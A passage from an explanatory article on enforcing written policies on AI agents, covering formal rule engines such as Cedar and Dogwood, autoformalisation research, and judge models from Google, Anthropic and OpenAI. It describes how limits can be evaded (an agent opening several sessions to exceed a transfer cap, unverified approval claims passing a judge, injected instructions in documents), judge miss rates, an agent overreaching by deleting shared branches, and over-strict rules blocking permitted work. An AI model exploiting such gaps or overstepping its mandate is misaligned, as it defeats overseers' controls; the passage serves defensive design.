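The shop has two sentences of this kind. The agent must pass reports of faulty goods to the guarantee team, and it must send a manager any claim that staff promised a refund. Both belong in the agent's instructions or in the software that routes messages. If issue_refund had an argument for the customer's reason, the engine could at least refuse refunds for faulty goods, but it would depend on the model to fill in that argument correctly.

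Sometimes a condition is precise but the rule language has no way to express it. Dogwood cannot enforce a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on public holidays, because it doesn't support days of the week or holiday calendars. The bank's payment system probably supports both, so the ban could go there. AWS also suggests checking whether a similar rule would work, or leaving the decision to a person.

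The last kind is a limit that depends on events the engine has no record of. A bank may want to allow each customer ten transfers a day across all their sessions, but Dogwood's history covers only one session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, that history also goes back no more than 24 hours, and the calling software supplies the session's ID, so starting a new session restarts the count. Limits like this belong in a system that records every transfer, such as the bank's own ledger.

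The $50,000 cap has the same weakness. A compliance officer would probably take "in the past 12 hours" to mean all of a customer's transfers, but the rule adds up only those in the current session. An agent that opened three sessions could move $150,000 without breaking the rule. AWS explains elsewhere in its post that history is limited to one session, but the sentence that sets the cap does not mention sessions, and the translated rule looks correct.

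Only the first two of the five sentences in the shop's draft become rules. These are the permission to give refunds and the ban on refunds after 90 days. The next two are requests for an action. The last sentence, that it makes no difference how long someone has been a customer, needs no rule because the permission does not mention length of time as a customer. It is still worth keeping for the staff who deal with complaints.

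### Whether precise prose is just code

The bank's cap is 16 words long in AWS's version. With the gaps filled, it might read:

> Refuse a transfer if its amount plus the total of all transfers attempted from the same account in this session during the previous 12 hours exceeds $50,000. Count failed attempts, but not those the policy engine refused.

That sentence is 40 words long and is starting to resemble a program. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that formal notation rules out a lot of nonsense, whereas ordinary language makes it easy to write "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". If someone has to think as carefully as a programmer to write the sentence, plain language may save them little more than the work of learning a programming language's syntax.

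The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes a modern version of this argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). OpenAI had published a program for coordinating agents and presented it as the product of a written specification. Gonzalez found that the specification contained lists of database fields, formulas and passages of near-code, and was a sixth as long as the program. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build the program from the specification in another language, the result had several bugs and did not work. That was one trial in March 2026, and newer models may well do better, but the bank would still have to specify whether failed transfers count.

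The objection is right about the effort but overstates how much detail a policy needs. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a reply to the same argument, points out that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and is precise enough once its owner would be happy with any of them. For example, Cao's retail policy let the agent call certain tools only once per order, without saying whether a failed call counted. This never affected a result, because the tools themselves blocked further changes. The bank's cap needs more detail because its two readings give different answers, and the difference matters to the bank.

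Brooker (2025), in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, replies that people have always specified programs in ordinary language. Customers say roughly what they want, and programmers ask questions and repeat the request back until both sides agree. Brooker works on agent policy at AWS, so this view suits the company's product, but it also fairly describes how most software gets written.

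The main benefit of writing a policy in prose is that the people responsible for it can read it and argue with it. The head of finance can object to "count attempts that failed" but would probably never notice the same choice in Dogwood. If the sentence doesn't say whether failed attempts count, a programmer or a translation model will decide instead. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers behind the speeding experiment similarly warned that someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide seemingly minor details of this kind.

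This benefit depends on the owners taking part, which they don't always do. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of US bankruptcy law into software that advises people on their debts. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student, and the rest had only computer scientists. Only two of the 15 programs, one from each kind of team, gave complete and correct advice on all three types of debt in the text. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the program worked and eventually wrote instructions that were close to code. Whole programs are harder to check than single rules, and the participants were students who worked for a few hours, but a compliance officer might just as easily leave the testing to an engineer.

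### When the number replaces the purpose

A rule can also become precise in the wrong way. Under the law that Escher and colleagues used, people can have their student loans cancelled if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that courts interpret with some discretion. Five of the six teams with a law student replaced it with definite tests that were stricter than the courts' standards. The teams' programs were easier to apply than the law, but they would have discouraged people who might have qualified.

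Replacing "reasonable" with "less than $10,000", as AWS advises, carries the same risk. The new rule allows a $9,900 transfer to a stranger at three in the morning and refuses a $10,500 transfer to the customer's own savings account. In the speeding experiment, a car with its cruise control set to the limit still exceeded it on hills. Police officers usually ignore that, but a strict program does not. Nearly all the programmers told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own software.

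One remedy is to use the number only for clear cases and have a person decide the others. The shop could allow refunds below $500, refuse those above $1,000 and send the rest to a manager. Another remedy is to record the reason for each rule, so that reviewers can tell when the number no longer serves its purpose. AWS advises customers to remove background and reasons from a document before translating it, because its software is meant to translate rules, not summarise. The shop should therefore keep the reasons in its own copy of the policy and give the software only the rules.

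## Translating prose into formal rules

Once the compliance officer has settled the wording of a policy, someone has to translate it into a language that a policy engine can evaluate. AWS considers it reasonable to do this by hand for a small set of rules. For a longer document, a language model usually writes the formal rules and other software checks them, a process called autoformalisation. The checks reliably catch a rule that names a nonexistent tool, but they are much worse at catching one that runs without error and enforces something unintended.

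### How AWS turns a document into rules

In March 2026, the translator in AWS's product wrote rules only in Cedar. The version AWS described in August also writes them in Dogwood. AWS's example is a bank whose customer service agent has five tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | account | whether the caller is verified |
| initiate_transfer | account, destination account, amount | a confirmation |
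| issue_refund | account, charge ID, amount | whether the refund was made |
| file_dispute | account, description | a case ID |
| request_approval | charge ID | whether a supervisor approved |

The translator receives this tool schema and the bank's policy document. It first splits the document into single requirements, because one numbered clause in a staff manual often contains several. This can wrongly separate conditions that must hold together. For example, the bank allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500. If the translator wrote one permit for the hours and another for the amount, meeting either condition would be enough. The agent could then refund $10,000 at noon or $100 at midnight. In AWS's example, the translator avoids this by putting both conditions into one rule.

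Next, the translator returns a separate list of the requirements that the engine can't enforce. Someone has to find another way to enforce each of them. If the bank loads the finished rules and never looks at the list, it drops those requirements unintentionally.

A language model then translates each remaining requirement, using the names in the schema. A sentence that grants something becomes a permit rule, and a sentence that limits something becomes a forbid rule. Dogwood's compiler checks each rule. If it rejects one, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The bank gets each finished rule next to the sentence it came from.

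Sometimes the translator has to supply a detail the document lacks. The bank's policy bars dispute descriptions that contain a social security number. The formal rule sends each description to a detection service and refuses it if the service's confidence is 0.2 or higher. That threshold is the default for the check, and nobody at the bank chose it. A compliance officer who read only the English sentence would not know that a description can be refused on such weak evidence.

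### Cedar and Dogwood

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so its rules can't check whether a supervisor approved a refund 20 minutes ago. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on the session's history, which can test whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or what a running total comes to. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood computes the answer from the recorded events and puts it in a field of the request, and Cedar then decides as usual. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, so existing rules keep working.

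Rules that depend on the history of events have drawbacks. Someone has to store the events securely, and a decision can take longer as the record grows. AWS allows at most 25 such rules per engine. More seriously, Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them. Those tools can compare two sets of plain Cedar rules over every possible request, while ordinary testing covers only the requests that someone thought to try. AWS gives this limitation as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. A company that wants the analysis has reason to keep a rule in plain Cedar unless the rule needs the history.

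Changing a history-based rule also ends every open session, and the new sessions start with an empty record. A supervisor's approval from five minutes earlier disappears, which is inconvenient but safe. The count of refunds already given disappears too, so an agent that had used up its hourly allowance gets a new one.

### The bank's refund rules

The bank's rule about hours and amounts comes out as follows, with a few prefixes removed to make it easier to read:

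```
permit (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { now.toTime() >= duration("9h") && now.toTime() <= duration("17h") }
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };
```

The bank defines business hours as 9:00 to 17:00 UTC. Both "when" conditions must hold. Another sentence in its policy requires a supervisor's approval, no more than 30 minutes old, for any refund above $500:

```
forbid (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
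when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
    formerly within 30m "request_approval"::response {
        input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The line with charge_id twice requires the charge in the earlier approval to be the same as the charge in the current request. The word "response" means that the supervisor must have answered, and the line below the charge ID requires the answer to be yes. Four requests show how the two rules combine:

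| Request | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 at 11:00, approved 20 minutes earlier | yes | no | allowed |
| $600 at 11:00, approved 35 minutes earlier | yes | yes | refused, because the approval is too old |
| $2,600 at 11:00, approved 20 minutes earlier | no | no | refused, because nothing permits it |
| $400 at 18:00, no approval needed | no | no | refused, because nothing permits it |

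The supervisor's approval makes no difference to the $2,600 refund, because it lifts a prohibition without granting permission. If the bank meant to let supervisors approve larger refunds, these rules are wrong, even though each one matches the sentence it translates.

The formal text also raises questions that are easy to miss in the English. The approval specifies a charge but no amount, so a supervisor who agrees to refund $600 of a large charge has also approved a refund of $2,400 on it. "Business hours" includes Saturdays and Sundays, because the definition covers only the time of day. The bank probably hasn't considered these results, though it may be happy with them.

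The table also assumes that the agent is permitted to call request_approval, verify_identity and file_dispute. None of the six rules translated in AWS's post permits those calls, so the engine would refuse them under default deny. A refused request for approval could never satisfy the condition that checks for a supervisor's response. Transfers would be refused too, because the transfer rule requires a verified caller. With these six rules alone, the agent could only give small refunds during the day.

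AWS presents the six rules as extracts, so the full document may include the missing permissions. But a manual for human staff probably wouldn't mention that a clerk may ask a supervisor a question. Even if the permissions are missing, each of the six rules would pass validation, because each is correct.

### Rules that require an action

AWS's translator sets aside sentences that ask for an action. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system that translates some of these sentences, built for CAR-bench, a test of voice assistants in cars. One sentence in the test's policy requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning.

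At the start of a conversation, a language model turns that sentence into a small record containing the tool that reads the window positions, the condition "greater than 20", and the call that closes a window. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The software finds two windows above the limit and sends back the measurements and the exact calls that would close those windows. The assistant then has to revise its proposal.

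Before checking, the software works out what state the car would be in after the proposed actions. If the assistant also proposed opening every window halfway, it would have to add calls to close them all again. Once the proposal includes those calls, the software requires no further actions.

The results were modest. On 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each, the system succeeded at least once on 24 tasks and all three times on 16, compared with 20 and 15 for the organisers' baseline. It took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2. It also guarantees less than a policy engine does, because if errors remain after the last round of checks, the assistant revises once more and the published algorithm releases the result without checking it again.

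A similar system might help the shop, whose agent must pass reports of faulty goods to the guarantee team. The difficulty would be checking the condition, because a program can read that a window is 25% open but can't recognise a customer's complaint about a kettle as a report of faulty goods.

### What validation can prove

A validator can find many of the mistakes that a model might make in a rule like the bank's approval rule, but not all of them:

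| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A missing bracket | the parser |
| "request_aproval" for "request_approval" | comparison with the schema |
| An amount compared with a word | the type check |
| A condition that the amount be above $500 and below $100 | Cedar's analysis tools, if no rule uses the session's history |
| 50 minutes where the policy has 30 | nothing automatic |
| No link between the approval and the charge | nothing automatic |

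The last mistake is the most dangerous, because an approval of one charge would then clear refunds of others. Without the line about charge_id, the rule would still parse, every name in it would exist, and it would contradict nothing. Customers can set AWS's service to reject any rule for which validation reports a finding, but validation would report none here. AWS leaves it to the document's owner to compare the rule with the original sentence.

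According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a translation is correct only if the prose and the formal rules entail each other. In every situation the agent can reach, the formal rules must permit every action the prose permits and no others.

No program can directly check whether a formal rule correctly translates a prose policy, because the prose often has more than one reading. A bank's cap on transfers, for example, could include failed transfers or exclude them. Any formal rule will match one reading and contradict the other, so nobody can judge the translation until someone chooses a reading. A language model can choose, but then the check is only as reliable as the model's judgement, and the model might choose differently on another run.

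The paper suggests three ways to make the problem smaller, and treats all of them as open research problems. People could define words such as "sensitive" before translation begins. They could also restrict the forms that the prose or the rules may take, as IBM's SPARCLE did with its limited English 20 years ago. Or a translator could have a known limit on how far its rules might depart from the text.

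### Checking the meaning anyway

Several systems try to get closer to this standard than a validator can. The company Sondera uses a second model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a loop in which one model writes Cedar rules and two critics review them. One critic is ordinary software that checks for syntax errors, unknown names, conflicts, and rules that can never apply. The other is a language model that judges whether the rules reflect the spirit of the original text. This second model might well notice the missing link between an approval and a charge, but it might also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the model that wrote the rule.

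Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translate prose into Datalog, a language first developed for querying databases. One of their rules bans sending information outside the company if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies action *a* when all three conditions on the right hold. Other rules spread the labels "tainted" and "has secret" from one event to the next, so an email counts as tainted if it depends on a message that depends on an untrusted document. The software therefore has to record which messages and tool results could have influenced each action.

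Palumbo and colleagues compare the rules with the text in both directions. They check coverage by looking for requirements that have no rule, and faithfulness by looking for rules that have no basis in the text. They state that the translation still carries no formal guarantee. The two checks would also miss the gap in the bank's example, because the rules fully match the six sentences, which never mention permission to ask a supervisor.

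*Executable Governance for AI* describes Policy-to-Tests, a translator that puts each requirement into a standard record of its scope, conditions, exceptions and the evidence needed to show compliance. A reviewer can notice an empty exceptions field more easily than a missing clause in a line of code, and can then ask whether there really are no exceptions. However, a model still fills in the record.

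AutoCedar, a system from Vatsa and colleagues, has a reviewer approve the meaning of a document before anyone writes the final rules. A model first breaks the document into single conditions and works out how they fit together. In one of the paper's examples, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". The word "also" probably gives producers a right of their own, but the sentence could mean that a band member must be a producer as well. The reviewer, who can be a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks about that too.

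An ordinary program then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final rules must allow, and a ceiling is a limit on what they may allow. For the bank, the floor would include a $300 refund at 10:00, and the ceiling would exclude a $2,600 refund. If the approved conditions had included permission to ask a supervisor, the six rules would not have met the resulting floor.

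A model writes the policy only after that. Cedar's analysis tools then compare the policy with the floors and ceilings over every possible request. If the policy allows too much, the tools produce an example of a request it should have refused, and the model is told to tighten the rules. In a demonstration, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the rule against downloading embargoed tracks, and the tools produced an example in which a producer downloads one. Because the method depends on these tools, it would not work on the bank's 30-minute approval rule, which needs the session's history.

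AutoCedar was tested on 200 short policies, using separately compiled rules as the correct answers. Its rules allowed exactly the right requests for 178 policies (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the rules directly. The difference was larger on three real requirements documents, which covered course registration, conference reviewing and health records. AutoCedar decided 268 of their 316 test requests correctly (85%), while direct generation decided 109 correctly (34%). Direct generation failed mostly on the health records, where it used generic categories that lost important distinctions.

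AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases. All 197 policies passed all its checks, but 19 were still wrong. In each of the 19, the mistake was in the approved floors or ceilings. In 17, the floor included requests that should have been refused, so the policy had to allow them.

A compliance officer might have caught some of these mistakes, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the method with human reviewers. The prose in the 200 cases is also more explicit than most real policies, because a language model wrote it from structured specifications.

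### Coverage and usefulness

Sondera tested its translator on a policy for agents that work with medical records. The policy comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, in which researchers developed safety rules for MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks such as looking up a patient's results or ordering medication. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of the rules, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38. The researchers then programmed checks for 23 of the 88 by hand. Software could have enforced ten more, but the researchers left these out because they required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

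Mondl and colleagues put the same 88 rules through their translator and report that the result covers more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded checks. They then replayed recorded sessions to see which ones the translated rules would have blocked. The agent had only general web tools in some sessions, eight dedicated medical tools in others, and the dedicated tools plus the hand-coded checks in a third group. Some sessions were adversarial, with prompts designed to make the agent break the policy.

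| Sessions | Broke a hand-coded rule | Blocked by translated rules | Blocked, of those that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, general tools | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, dedicated tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, with hand-coded checks | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, general tools | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, dedicated tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
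| Adversarial, with hand-coded checks | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues present the high block rates as a sign of broader coverage. But a single rule against all writing would have blocked the same 89 sessions in the first row and scored at least as well in the last column of every other row. That rule would also make an agent useless for many of the ordinary tasks, which contained no attempts to break the policy, because the agent could never add anything to a record.

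The refusals may still have been correct. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes anything, so an agent that skipped this step broke the rules even if the order was medically sensible. The third row makes this explanation less convincing, because the hand-coded version had its own confirmation step and the translated rules still blocked all but one of the sessions with a write. Perhaps those sessions broke other parts of the policy, or perhaps Sondera's software failed to recognise the confirmations. The published figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

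With dedicated tools, the rules blocked 173 ordinary sessions. The agent tried to write in 79 of them and only looked things up in the other 94, which contradicts the paper's statement that the rules could not block a session in which the agent never tried to write. Two of the printed rules may explain this. The policy tells agents to retrieve only what they need, but the translated rule blocks any search that requests more than 50 results, a number that appears nowhere in the policy. The policy also tells agents to stop and report the failure when a tool returns an error, but the translated rule blocks every tool call after an error, apparently including a harmless second attempt at the same search.

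The claim about coverage is hard to assess too. Mondl and colleagues don't say how many of the 88 rules their translation covers. The appendix prints 39 prohibitions, only 19 of which cite the prose. The other 20 cite the code of the hand-coded version, which a model copied into Cedar to make the comparison fairer. One prohibition can cover several sentences, so 19 prohibitions might still cover more than 23 rules. But in both sets of sessions with general tools, the translated rules blocked fewer sessions than the hand-coded rules flagged.

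Some of the copied rules also combine badly with the translated ones. One rule copied from the code blocks any referral with a stated priority other than "stat", meaning urgent. Another, translated from the prose, blocks "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine referral therefore fails whether it is marked "routine" or "stat". A check for contradictions would not find this problem, because a referral marked "stat" passes both rules when the user asked for urgency.

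Many of the rules also depend on facts that Cedar receives from other software. To decide whether the user asked for urgency, for example, that software searches the conversation for phrases such as "right away" and passes Cedar a yes or no. The validator confirms that this yes-or-no field exists, but doesn't test whether the search finds the right phrases.

Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and they warn that developers faced with overly strict rules may turn the protection off. Replaying old sessions can't measure usefulness, because the recorded agent never receives the message that a call was refused. A live agent might respond to a refusal by getting the user's confirmation and then completing the order.

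The researchers who wrote the 23 checks did run live agents. With the dedicated tools, the agent completed 59% of the ordinary tasks without the checks and 67% with them. They think the error messages helped, because an agent that learned why a call was refused could correct it and try again.

Palumbo and colleagues also found that enforcing rules translated into Datalog raised success rates on a widely used test of customer service agents, from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks.

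The same researchers also show how much can depend on the choice of rules. They tested two sets of Datalog rules against attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Without either set, the attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time and the agent completed 83.7% of its ordinary tasks. Each set cut successful attacks to below 1%. One set refused most consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, and the agent completed 33.2% of its ordinary tasks. The other checked whether the user had asked for the particular action, and the agent completed 62.5%.

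## Letting a model judge actions against the policy text

A company can leave its policy in prose and have a judge model check each action the agent proposes against the text. The judge returns a verdict, usually with a sentence or two of explanation, and ordinary software enforces the verdict. Nobody has to translate the policy into formal rules, so a compliance officer can change it by editing a paragraph. But translation settles what the policy means before the agent starts work, while a judge has to interpret the text again for every action.

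### How Google's judge checks a refund

Google's version, called semantic governance policies, was still in preview in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). An administrator writes a rule in English and applies it to one tool or to all of an agent's tools. In an example from Google Cloud, the rule bans automatic refunds of more than $75, and a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order.

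The agent's model responds by proposing a call to the refund tool. A gateway intercepts the proposal before it reaches the agent, looks up the agent's rules, and sends them to the judge with the customer's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the proposed call. The judge returns "deny", so the gateway replaces the call, which the agent then can't carry out, with a refusal and a reason that the agent can pass on to the customer.

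By default, the judge also checks whether each call fits what the user asked for. Pogorelec describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then opens a document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The rule does not mention deletion, but the judge blocks the attempt because the user never asked for drafts to be deleted.

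The judge cannot look anything up, so Google tells customers to put facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions. Approvals are more of a problem. In another Google Cloud example, a marketing agent may not start a campaign without a manager's approval, and the judge blocks a $50,000 campaign because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the call. Nobody checks with the vice-president, so the judge would also allow the call if the user were mistaken about the approval. The AWS rule in the previous section instead required a recorded answer from the approval tool.

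### Organisation-written rules in Claude Code

The automated check that replaced most permission prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code is also a judge model. Fixed rules run first. They allow actions such as reading files and refuse any that the organisation has banned outright. The judge considers most of the rest, and an organisation can give it rules of its own in four lists:

| List | What the organisation describes | What overrides it |
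|---|---|---|
| environment | the repositories, domains and services it trusts | not applicable |
| hard_deny | actions to block in every case | nothing |
| soft_deny | destructive actions to block unless someone wants them | an entry in "allow", or an explicit request from the user |
| allow | exceptions to soft_deny | hard_deny |

A request counts as explicit only if it describes the exact action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

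Anthropic advises companies to write the entries as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. But companies also need to know how the judge's built-in rules work. For example, by default it treats a server as sensitive if "prod" is a separate word in its name, so it counts prod-db but not webprod01. A company that writes its own list must also include a marker that keeps the built-in entries, or its list will replace them. Developers can add "allow" entries that override the company's soft_deny entries, so a firm prohibition belongs in hard_deny or among the fixed rules.

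Claude Code's judge receives less information than Google's. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results that tools return. The explanations might persuade the judge that a bad action was justified, and the results might contain hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was worse at catching overreach when it also received this material. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without tool results, however, the judge cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up.

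The judge works in two stages. A quick check gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results from when the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model:

| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
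| Overreach missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the judge should not replace careful human review where mistakes would be very serious.

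When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. The agent usually recovers from a false block with one retry, which makes an overcautious judge easier to tolerate.

### Judges that take any policy

A company can also run a judge itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that anyone can download and use to classify text according to a policy supplied with it. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating without collecting thousands of examples to train a classifier. OpenAI designed the models to moderate text, not to control agents. To use one on tool calls, a company would have to write each call out as text and build the software that blocks calls that violate the policy.

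OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. Google, like AWS, prefers exact limits to words such as "reasonable". A judge will accept a vague rule that a translator would have to set aside, but its verdicts will be harder to predict. A company that uses a judge therefore saves less work on wording than it might expect.

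Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tried to automate the writing as well. In their system, a model reads a product's design documents, picks out the sentences that set limits, and sorts them into allowed and disallowed inputs and outputs. Another model checks its work. The software turns the results into instructions and examples for a judge, which security engineers review before use. The researchers tested this on a human-resources assistant and a system for a security operations centre (the team that watches a company's systems for attacks), both from real company projects.

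Extracting the rules worked badly. Security engineers had written their own versions of the policies for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the requirements for human resources and only 19.4% of those for security operations. The judges then classified 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system:

| Judge | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
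| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o's results good enough for a first line of defence, because the system blocks a high percentage of bad inputs. But they report only overall accuracy, so the errors could be mostly missed violations or mostly false blocks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

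One of the paper's examples also suggests that a verdict can follow the policy and still be unhelpful. The human-resources judge allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St", because the policy bars personal information that has not been anonymised. An employee who had moved would presumably need to send both messages.

### What each check costs

The judge processes the rules and the conversation for every verdict. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, checking one refund used 1,859 tokens (words or parts of words), only 43 of them for the answer. The shop's agent receives 300 refund requests a day. If it made two tool calls for each, one to look up the order and one to pay the refund, the judge would process about 1.1 million tokens a day. That is not much for a current model, but because each check includes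 the conversation so far, checking an action late in a long session takes more tokens than checking an early one.

The agent also has to wait for each verdict. Google's customers can see the delay for each request in their logs. They have to turn off streaming, in which a model's reply arrives piece by piece, because the judge cannot check streamed replies.

Vendors reduce this expense and delay mainly by sending the judge fewer actions. In Claude Code, fixed rules settle most actions before they reach the judge, and the second stage reuses most of the computation from the first. OpenAI warns that its judge can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. In its own services, it uses small, fast classifiers to select what a similar judge reads, and sometimes runs that judge in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even so, such checks took up as much as 16% of all computing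 in some of its launches. Checking in the background works better for a chat reply, which OpenAI can still interrupt, than for a refund, which the shop may have paid before the check finishes.

### The case for judgement and the case against

The best reason to use a judge is that the same command can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, as with the package installation that Watcher scored differently depending on the task. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. If the user had named the shared branches, the same command would have been correct. A formal rule can ban or allow such deletions, but whether this one was correct depended on the wording of the user's request.

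Two commands can look different but have the same effect. Anthropic's documentation warns that a fixed rule for commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared server, does not match the same command with an extra option between the two words. A model judging the command can consider what it does, however the agent wrote it.

The first objection is that the model's verdicts vary. Google acknowledges this, and recommends that customers watch the judge's verdicts for a while before letting it block anything. Variation is a nuisance when a developer has to retry a command, but it is more serious when two customers make the same request and only one gets a refund, because the shop can't point to any difference between them.

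Judges also seem to follow long policies less reliably. OpenAI's early testing suggested that its judge works best with a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly one page, although it can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt caused "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". OpenAI did not publish a figure for each added rule, but *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows how errors accumulate across policies. The larger model classified a text correctly under every policy it was given only 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the smaller one and 43.2% for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

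Those figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one mistake on any policy made the whole answer wrong. A judge that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. For an agent, though, a single wrong "deny" stops a legitimate action. Google's customers can limit the problem by attaching a rule to one tool, so that the judge considers the rule only when the agent proposes to use that tool.

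A model's decisions are also harder to audit. A policy engine can identify the formal rule that blocked a request, and anyone can run the same request again to confirm it. A judge model writes an explanation, which is easier for a compliance officer to read but may not be accurate. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy they were asked to apply. A company using Claude Code may not be able to read all the rules. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers, the built-in rules can differ from the ones the software prints for customers, and no command displays the server's version.

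### Different readings of the same policy

Some of this variation comes from the policy text, so a better judge would not remove it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One user, for example, wanted a paragraph promising a company's board that a project would halve its costs, with no caveats. Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour.

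Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5%, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Judges that flagged responses at random at these rates would have agreed about half the time. The three judges' Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's specification asks for factual accuracy. o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude found one because it left out well-established science. In another case, Claude accepted an answer about how banks assess loans that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most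 came from different interpretations rather than oversights.

The requests were deliberately difficult, and judges would agree more often about ordinary ones. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations between people and chatbots. Five openly available models judged whether the chatbot's responses followed each of 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic used to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

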